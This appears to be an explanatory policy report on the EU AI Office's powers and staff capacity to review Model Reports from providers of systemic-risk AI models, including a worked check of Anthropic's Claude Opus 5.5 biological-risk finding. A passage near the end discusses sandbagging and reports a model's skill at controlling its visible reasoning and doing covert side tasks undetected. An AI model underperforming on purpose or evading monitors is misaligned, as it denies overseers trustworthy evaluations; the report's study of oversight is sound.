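# The EU AI Office's capacity to review documentation from providers of systemic-risk AI models

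## What is the EU AI Office, and what may it demand from developers?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises companies developing general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It works under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess the models' large-scale risks and document their work. Most of the large developers have also undertaken to send the Office a report on each such model. The reports are confidential, and the Office publishes little about how it reads them, so outsiders disagree over whether it can examine them properly or mostly files them away. Much of that disagreement concerns the Office's staff and expertise, but the law determines what the Office may ask for and what a developer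 risks by refusing.

### A part of the Commission

The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, and has no legal standing of its own. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring*, on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, reproduces both passages. The Office's staff therefore review documents and question developers, while the Commission itself decides on any fine.

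The EU AI Office promotes AI as well as policing developers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers, and several of the units promote AI in robotics, health and industry at large. Two units matter for the supervision of advanced models. The AI Safety unit assesses systemic-risk models, and the Regulation and Compliance unit handles the legal side. These two units hold about half of the Office's staff, according to figures that a Commission official gave to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. One of the two advisers, the Lead Scientific Adviser, supports work on model testing.

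National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Who enforces a rule depends on whether it covers a model, the trained core that can serve many purposes, or an AI system, the finished product that someone builds around it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid arrangement in which Member States handle the rules for systems, with some help from Brussels, and the Commission alone handles the rules for models. A developer therefore deals with one supervisor for its model instead of 27.

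The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, and systems that come from the same corporate group as their underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and justice. This adds to the Office's work but doesn't change the rules for models.

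### Which models, and which companies

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model in EU texts) is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. Because "wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb, which its *General FAQ* summarises. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

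Under Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 51*), a model is classed as systemic-risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The July 2025 guidelines, as published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the Union market significantly. The Commission's notice on the start of enforcement lists examples, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

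Computation is a crude proxy for danger, so the Act lets both providers and the Commission correct for it. A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the Office. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

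A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training a large model takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing power. A developer can therefore often foresee that a model will meet the threshold before training ends.

The Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is based. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is offered through downloads, cloud services, apps or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model). It also counts internal use if the company needs the model to provide a product to others or if the use affects people's rights. A company that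 modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so very few will.

Article 53 requires all providers to keep technical documentation on their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Article 53 duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

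### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Under the Act itself, a provider must send the Office its notification and incident reports without being asked, but it hands over technical documentation only on request. Regular risk documents come instead through the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and later, together with the Member States' representatives on the AI Board, accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter agrees to give the Office a standing Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report on each systemic-risk model. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models.

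In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 at the start. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the Office's workload because many, such as Aleph Alpha, Fastweb, Pleias and WRITER, are smaller or more specialised firms, and the Commission expects the safety chapter to concern only a small number of providers.

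xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears separately because it signed the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else, as it had announced in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). For transparency and copyright it has to show compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported at the time, and by July 2026 it still had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are also missing from the list.

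A provider of a systemic-risk model that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. It owes the same risk assessment as a signatory, but must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission warns non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signatories get what the guidelines call "increased trust", meaning that the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. However, as the Future of Life Institute points out in an overview of the enforcement rules, adherence to the Code creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

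### Three dates

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office promised that, during that year, it would treat signatories who had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the enforcement date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in a note to clients.

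Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. Leading developers replace their flagship models within months, so this grace period probably covers few of the models that cause the most concern. However, the Office cannot yet hold every widely used model to the full rules.

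### From a request for documents to a fine

The Act gives the Commission escalating powers, starting with requests for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It can therefore follow up on a thin report, provided that someone at the Office notices what is missing and knows what to ask for. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

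The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The Office may do this if the documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert. In the second case, it need not request documents first. The Commission may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to test it.

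The Commission may also order providers to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to request compliance covers Article 54, on the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the Union, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". On a plain reading, an official who finds a risk assessment unconvincing must therefore have the model evaluated before ordering the company to reduce the risk. Christoph and the Future of Life Institute both summarise the power to request compliance more broadly, as covering providers' obligations in general, and only the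 Court of Justice can settle what the text means.

The Commission has three ways around this gap. First, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting measures, and the Commission may make binding any commitments the provider offers there. Second, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model if this is necessary and appropriate, with no explicit requirement to evaluate the model first. Third, it can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first ordering any measures.

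Those fines have caused some confusion. Christoph, writing in the online journal *Lawfare*, puts the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for most breaches, but at 1 per cent or €7.5 million for a provider that refuses information or access to its model. The Act contains no such discount for model providers. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, has a single ceiling of 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher, and applies it to all four grounds:

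- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

The lower figure seems to come from Article 99. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that this article covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The difference is large. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A lower fine for withholding documents would also give a company with something to hide a reason to withhold them, and the Act does not set one.

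To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, give it a chance to respond to preliminary findings, and keep the fine proportionate, taking into account any commitments under the Code. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Office plans to hold technical compliance dialogues before it uses its formal powers. In these informal exchanges, which outsiders see little of, its staff question a provider about its practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a question-and-answer page on the change of August 2026, calls the dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice". The Office had held them for a year before it could compel anyone, and it expects to intensify them, using its formal powers when dialogue does not suffice. Providers now know that the Office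 can turn a polite question into a formal request.

### No licence to sell

The Office does not approve models at any of these steps. Article 52 obliges a provider to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and the notification must show that the model meets the criterion for that class (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). If the provider disputes the classification, the Commission's decision determines which duties apply, not whether the model may go on sale.

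The Act requires the provider to have a model tested before it first reaches the market, but doesn't specify whether the company's own staff or outsiders must do the testing, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, which certain bodies independent of the provider assess before they enter the market, according to Marcelin. No such body assesses frontier models before release.

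A company may therefore launch a model in Europe before anyone at the Office has approved, or even read, its Model Report. "Reviewing" a report here means supervising the company, mostly after release. The Office can learn of a model earlier, through the notification or in a dialogue, and its staff can raise objections then. But when the Commission described its plans for the first year of the rules, it offered signatories close collaboration so that their models could reach the EU market "without delay".

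## What is in a Model Report, and what does checking one involve?

A Model Report is a company's written case for putting a systemic-risk model on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out its contents in Commitment 7 of the Safety and Security chapter. Earlier commitments govern how a signatory looks for risks, tests for them and decides whether they are acceptable. The Model Report records what the company did and found.

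The Model Report builds on the signatory's Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework describes how the company grades risks, what protections it will add at each grade, who is responsible, and when it expects a model to exceed the highest grade its models have reached so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has released a sample Framework that companies can copy (METR, 2025). A reviewer needs both documents because, in the Model Report, the company applies limits that it set for itself in the Framework.

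### The parts of a Model Report

Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe the model's architecture, training and capabilities at a high level, and to explain how the model differs from the company's other models. The signatory also lists the versions on the market and explains how people use the model, including to develop or oversee other models. It must also supply a specification of how it intends the model to behave, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything) and the topics the model should refuse. Developers increasingly write such specifications anyway. GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* mentions OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

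The core of the report is the signatory's reasons for going ahead, which Measure 7.2 requires. The signatory must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders had input into it.

That justification depends on tiers, which are levels of risk that the company defines in its Framework, mainly by what a model can do. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and users who get around the protections. The Code fixes neither the tiers nor the size of the margin, so an official has to judge whether the company's own limit makes sense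 rather than compare the report with a legal maximum.

Measure 7.3 requires the evidence, which will usually be the longest part of the report. Every signatory must examine four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation) and search for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the signatory describes how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

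The signatory then gives all the results of the relevant evaluations, explains how it ran and scored them, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It must describe its "elicitation", which means using better prompts, tools, computing time or extra training to bring out a model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the signatory put too little effort into elicitation.

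The signatory also attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results independently. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a broken tool spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a reviewer would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples if a reviewer thinks to do so.

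Under Measure 7.3, the signatory also describes its safety mitigations, such as filters on what the model may answer, and their limits. It names the attackers its security is meant to keep out and explains how its defences do this. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the Office some advance notice.

Measure 7.4 covers reports from outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In either case it must explain why in the Model Report, and after a failed search it must also allow for the added uncertainty.

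Under Measure 7.5, the report describes developments that change the wider picture of risk, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Under Measure 7.6, each updated report has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. A careful reviewer would probably start with the changelog.

### Deadlines, delays and redactions

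| Document | When it is due | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company approves it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. The Office gets access within five business days of approval. | 1.1, 1.4 |
| Framework assessment | Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the Framework or its own adherence to it | 1.3 |
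| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | 7.7 |
| Update after a deliberate change to a model | The company completes it before the changed model goes on the market. The Office gets access within five business days of approval. | 7.6, 7.7 |
| Regular update | At least every six months, for a company's most capable models | 7.6 |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 9.3 |
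| Later incident reports | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that | 9.3 |

The Office should have a new signatory's Framework about a week before release, but it may not receive the Model Report until release day. It may see an updated report only after the changed model is on sale. A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report needs to give only the reasons for release and the changes to the wider picture of risk, so the Office could have a company's conclusions without its test results for up to three weeks.

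A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the signatory has identified. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. At that pace, new Model Reports will often arrive before regular updates are due.

The reporting period for an incident begins when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later.

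Some reports may be shorter. Small and medium-sized companies can reduce the level of detail to fit their capacity, and any signatory can refer to documents it has already sent or combine closely connected models in a single report. "Similarly safe or safer" status also reduces the work by removing the need for outside evaluators and a published summary. To claim it, a company must show under Appendix 2 that, compared with a reference model, the new model creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from immaterial gains, and has no known feature that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must either predate the Code or have been through the full process. In the second case, the Office must have received the reference model's report, but the Code does not require the Office to have read or accepted it. A weak report that nobody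 challenged could therefore support lighter treatment of later models.

Signatories may redact very little of what they send the Office. They must submit the complete Framework, and may black out parts of a Model Report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. For an American company, that exception would most plausibly affect tests on nuclear, biological or cyber risks that involve classified material. Incident reports may omit information that other EU law protects. The summaries that signatories publish under Measure 10.2 may also leave out commercial secrets and details that would help people defeat the safeguards. The public may therefore see much less than the Office does.

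### What non-signatories supply

A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to give the Office a Model Report. It still has to meet the Act's requirements, including reporting serious incidents without undue delay, but the fixed deadlines for those reports come from the Code.

The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) distinguishes the documentation that Annex XI of the Act requires of every provider from a further section that applies only to systemic-risk models. Measure 10.1, which covers that section for signatories, lists detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. This list gives a fair idea of what non-signatories must have ready.

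The Office gets this material only on request, as it does the general technical details that signatories record in the *Model Documentation Form*. Non-signatories also don't have to follow the Code's structure. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who drafted the safety chapter describe it as one way of complying with a subset of the duties.

The Office may receive test results from a non-signatory with no argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. It can request the argument under Article 91, but its staff must first work out how the company's method relates to the Act. A non-signatory's documents will probably take longer to review than a signatory's, even if they are shorter.

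### Three depths of review

The Code sets no standard for how the Office reviews a Model Report. An official could check that every part of the report is there (completeness), judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion (reasoning), or find out whether the evidence is true (verification). These checks take very different amounts of work.

Checking whether a Model Report is complete means patiently comparing it with the Code. A lawyer or policy officer who knows roughly how companies test models could do most of this work. The main obstacle is length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of the tests before release, runs to more than 200 pages, although many of them cover subjects outside the Code. A reasonable guess is that checking a report of that size would take a day or two. The work also takes some judgment, because a report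 may legitimately omit an item. If there is no outside evaluation, for instance, the reader has to find the company's explanation and see which exception it claims.

To judge the reasoning, a reviewer must know the risk in question and understand how tests can mislead. The Code's standards for companies' own evaluators indicate the expertise this takes. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should have, for example, a relevant doctorate or equivalent research experience, a record of designing established evaluations, or three years' work in the field. An official looking for flaws in their reasoning will need similar knowledge. One person is unlikely to have enough of it for all four compulsory risks, because a virologist, for example, has no special knowledge of cyber-attacks. A small team might need one to three weeks to review a new model, and less for an update that changes little.

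Verifying a Model Report requires more than reading it, and can involve going through raw transcripts, questioning the people who ran the tests, or testing the model directly. Testing requires engineers, computing power and access to the model, ideally including a version without safeguards. Appendix 3.4 of the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. At 20 days per risk, one team would need 80 business days to test a model for all four compulsory risks, and four teams working in parallel would need 20.

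Outside evaluators often have less time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and used five tasks to examine only how much the model speeds up AI research. METR called the result preliminary.

### Checking one claim

Claude Opus 5.5 is a useful test case because Anthropic published a system card with it on 22 September 2026. The card is an imperfect substitute for the confidential Model Report. The Code requires a Model Report to include some information that companies need not publish, so the report may include details missing from the card.

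Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model has "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities. These are Anthropic's own thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic bases its argument on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier and judged to fall short of CB-2. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts. The company released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

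To check completeness, a reviewer can quickly confirm that the card contains a threshold, a conclusion, an argument and a description of safeguards. In the Model Report, the reviewer would also look for the full test results, the random samples and the safety margin.

An official checking for external evaluation needs to see which risks the evaluators tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. METR's work concerned AI research and has no bearing on weapons. METR also says that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, that it was not paid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. An official should therefore not tick "external evaluation" because of METR's report alone. The Model Report should contain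 an outside evaluation of chemical and biological risk, or explain which of the two exceptions applies. Opus 5.5's resemblance to Mythos 5.1 might support a claim that it is similarly safe, but whether Anthropic made that claim to the Office is not public.

**Reasoning.** An argument by comparison can be no stronger than the finding it starts from. Anthropic held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In June it had placed an earlier model, Mythos 5, below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July it also placed Opus 5 below CB-2. Several models in a row could fall just short of a threshold, but a reviewer should ask how much room remains below it and where the safety margin appears in the argument.

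Outsiders have already done a desk review of the Mythos 5.1 finding. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but describes the evidence as thin. Much of it comes from the judgments of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, on the design of RNA sequences, underestimated the model. Anthropic gave it two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), which would cost a customer about $50. Human participants had up to two or three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour that the reviewers cite for such researchers. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A good desk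 reviewer can find this sort of problem without access to the model. The problem applies to Opus 5.5 only as far as Anthropic's comparison of the two models supports that, so the desk reviewer would need to check what budget Opus 5.5 had.

The finding that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses means it may have improved on others. A reviewer should ask for the whole list, with a note on which weaknesses remain and whether those alone would keep a model below CB-2.

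Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policy documents. The threshold previously focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires a model that could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its safety policy.

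The new wording sounds harder to meet. In June, Anthropic judged under it that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not reach CB-2. Such a model would arguably have met the old description. A reviewer can investigate this using the provider's documents, because Measure 1.3 requires signatories to explain in a changelog how and why they updated their Framework. The reviewer could also reasonably ask how "functional replacement" of an expert is measured, since tiers must be measurable.

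A biosecurity specialist and someone who knows evaluation methods would need perhaps a few days to do all this. They could reasonably conclude that the finding is plausible, and they would have half a dozen specific questions for the company.

The Office could answer some of those questions from Anthropic's files. It could request the experts' transcripts and have other specialists grade them without seeing the original scores. The LessWrong reviewers cite a precedent in which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public data and answers to follow-up questions. They want the same for every major release. Such a check would catch selective reporting and generous grading.

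It would not reveal what the model might have done in a better test. To find out whether the RNA score was too low, someone has to run the task again with a larger budget and see whether the score rises. The "disqualifying" weaknesses also have to be retested, because they might shrink if a skilled team gave the model better tools or trained it further, and even an honest document can't rule that out.

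A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no case of it. But Anthropic reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling its visible reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Transcripts are less reassuring for a model with those abilities, so a reviewer would want to know how Opus 5.5 did on the same tests.

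Even with unlimited access, reviewers could not directly measure how much a model helps people build a novel weapon, because nobody can ask two teams to try it, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. Every test in the card is a substitute for that experiment. Reviewers who had confirmed every score would still have to judge what a high or low score on designing RNA sequences implies about how much the model would help people trying to make a weapon.

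## How much material does the Office have to review?

The Commission does not appear to have said how many Model Reports it holds or how many models it treats as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public. The Commission's press release on the new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives no number of providers, models or reports either. Any figure for the Office's workload is therefore an estimate.

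### Providers and models

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They told the Office this repeatedly, according to their July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. The figure was a drafting assumption, not a count of companies. They also warned that hundreds of models might meet the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, up from only a handful when the Act passed.

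Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, apparently in June 2025. For models whose developers publish few details, Epoch estimates the training computation, partly from benchmark scores. The count is worldwide, so it includes models that may never have reached the EU market. It is also out of date, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

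There are many more general-purpose models than systemic-risk models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 of the training data summaries that every provider must publish and thought that 20 models still lacked one. Most of these roughly 60 models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

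The number of providers is also uncertain. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Office wrote in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its informal dialogues. If few of them had signed the Code, which has 21 signatories, there are at least about 50 providers of general-purpose models. If the drafters' assumption was about right, perhaps a quarter of these providers build systemic-risk models.

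Even a perfect list of products would not show how many reports the Office should receive, because companies group their models differently. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, one summary might legally cover both, but the lab plans to treat them as separate models. The lab also found that Google publishes one summary for a broad family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones within a family. Signatories may also combine closely connected models in one Model Report.

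Some material that companies owe may also arrive late or incomplete. In March 2026, before the Office could compel providers to share information, an official said that larger ones had been hesitant to do so, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

### An estimate of reports a year

The following estimate covers five signatories of the safety chapter that release advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral AI. The low case includes only new flagship models, while the high case includes every release that might need its own report, including smaller versions and significant upgrades.

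Between June and September 2026, Anthropic published safety assessments of Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The low case assumes that it publishes only these four in a year, and the high case assumes that it continues at the same pace for twelve months. The figures for the other four companies are assumptions about a typical year, not counts of their launches.

| | Low case | High case |
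|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 12 |
| Google | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral AI | 1 | 4 |
| New Model Reports | 12 | 36 |
| Updated reports | 5 | 10 |
| Total a year | 17 | 46 |

The estimate includes one update a year for each company in the low case and two in the high case. Companies replace models quickly, so six-monthly updates are rare, but deliberate changes to models on sale will lead to some others. Thirty reports a year, near the middle of the range, is a reasonable working figure.

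The true number could be higher, because Amazon and Microsoft have also signed the Code and would each owe reports if they have a model above the threshold. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not owe Model Reports, but the Office may have to request and read their documentation. The AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and noted that press reports rank Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the larger American models.

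Forecasts of model numbers provide a rough check on the estimate of 17 to 46. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts with 90 per cent confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Starting from Epoch's count of 33 in mid-2025, that would mean an average of 20 to 78 new models a year. The two sources count models differently, and growth accelerates in the forecast, so the early years should fall below the average. Not all of these models will be released in Europe. Still, the range overlaps with the estimate. The forecast's central figures are also likely to be too low because its database omits less notable models.

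The Commission could reduce the number by raising the threshold, as experts and EU governments have urged, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. The same forecast puts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase would remove somewhat more than half of the models above the current threshold. The reduction would be temporary, since Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A higher threshold would also mostly remove older and less capable models, while the largest developers' flagships, whose reports take the longest to review, would stay.

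### From reports to reviewers

A simple formula turns the number of reports into staff:

reviewers = reports a year × person-days per report ÷ 200

A full-time official works roughly 200 days a year after holidays, illness and training. To review 30 reports a year at 60 person-days each, the Office needs 9 reviewers (30 × 60 ÷ 200). At 200 person-days each, it needs 30 reviewers.

The time needed depends on the kind of review. Four specialists who spend three weeks judging a company's reasoning use 60 person-days. Verification takes far longer. A team of two or three people who spent 80 business days testing a model for all four risks that providers must assess would use about 200 person-days.

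| Depth of review | Person-days per report | Reviewers for 17 reports | Reviewers for 30 reports | Reviewers for 46 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the report is complete | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Judging the reasoning quickly | 15 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Judging the reasoning thoroughly | 60 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Verifying the results | 200 | 17 | 30 | 46 |

The number of staff needed depends far more on the depth of review than on the number of reports, which is uncertain. Going from the low case to the high case multiplies the staff needed by less than three, while going from a quick reading to verification multiplies it by 13. In the high case, one person could check every report for completeness in half a year. Verifying them all would require 46 reviewers, more than the 40 or so staff who work on AI safety according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service.

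The Office could review some reports more closely than others. Suppose it verified five of the 30 reports, one for each developer, reviewed ten thoroughly and read the other 15 quickly. That would take 1,825 person-days, or about 9 reviewers, the same number it would need to review all 30 thoroughly. Which plan is better depends on whether officials can tell in advance which five reports are worth verifying.

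The Office could also save time by permanently assigning the same reviewers to each company. Four reviewers would be enough if the first report from each of the five developers took 60 person-days and each of the other 25 reports took only 20 because the reviewers already knew the company's methods. But reviewers who look mainly at what changed since the last report can miss a risk that grows a little with each model.

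The formula understates how hard staffing is because it treats reviewers as interchangeable. If nine reviewers are divided evenly among the four compulsory risks, each risk has about two specialists. If one of the two biologists leaves, the Office loses half its capacity to review biological risk until it finds another, because spare cybersecurity experts can't do that work.

### Other work for the same people

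The formula also assumes that reviewers spend all their time reviewing Model Reports. If other duties take half their time, the Office would need 18 reviewers instead of 9, or 60 instead of 30.

Some of that other work began in late August 2026, when the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Six weeks later, the Commission was still going through replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. Mondaq reports instead that the requests to the 30-odd companies concerned copyright and training data, and that a separate set on safety went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler, who is well placed to know because his firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*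 that systemic-risk providers received additional questions on Article 55. His account fits Mondaq's better. If both are right, the AI Safety unit has to examine only a minority of the replies, though these are likely to be the most technical.

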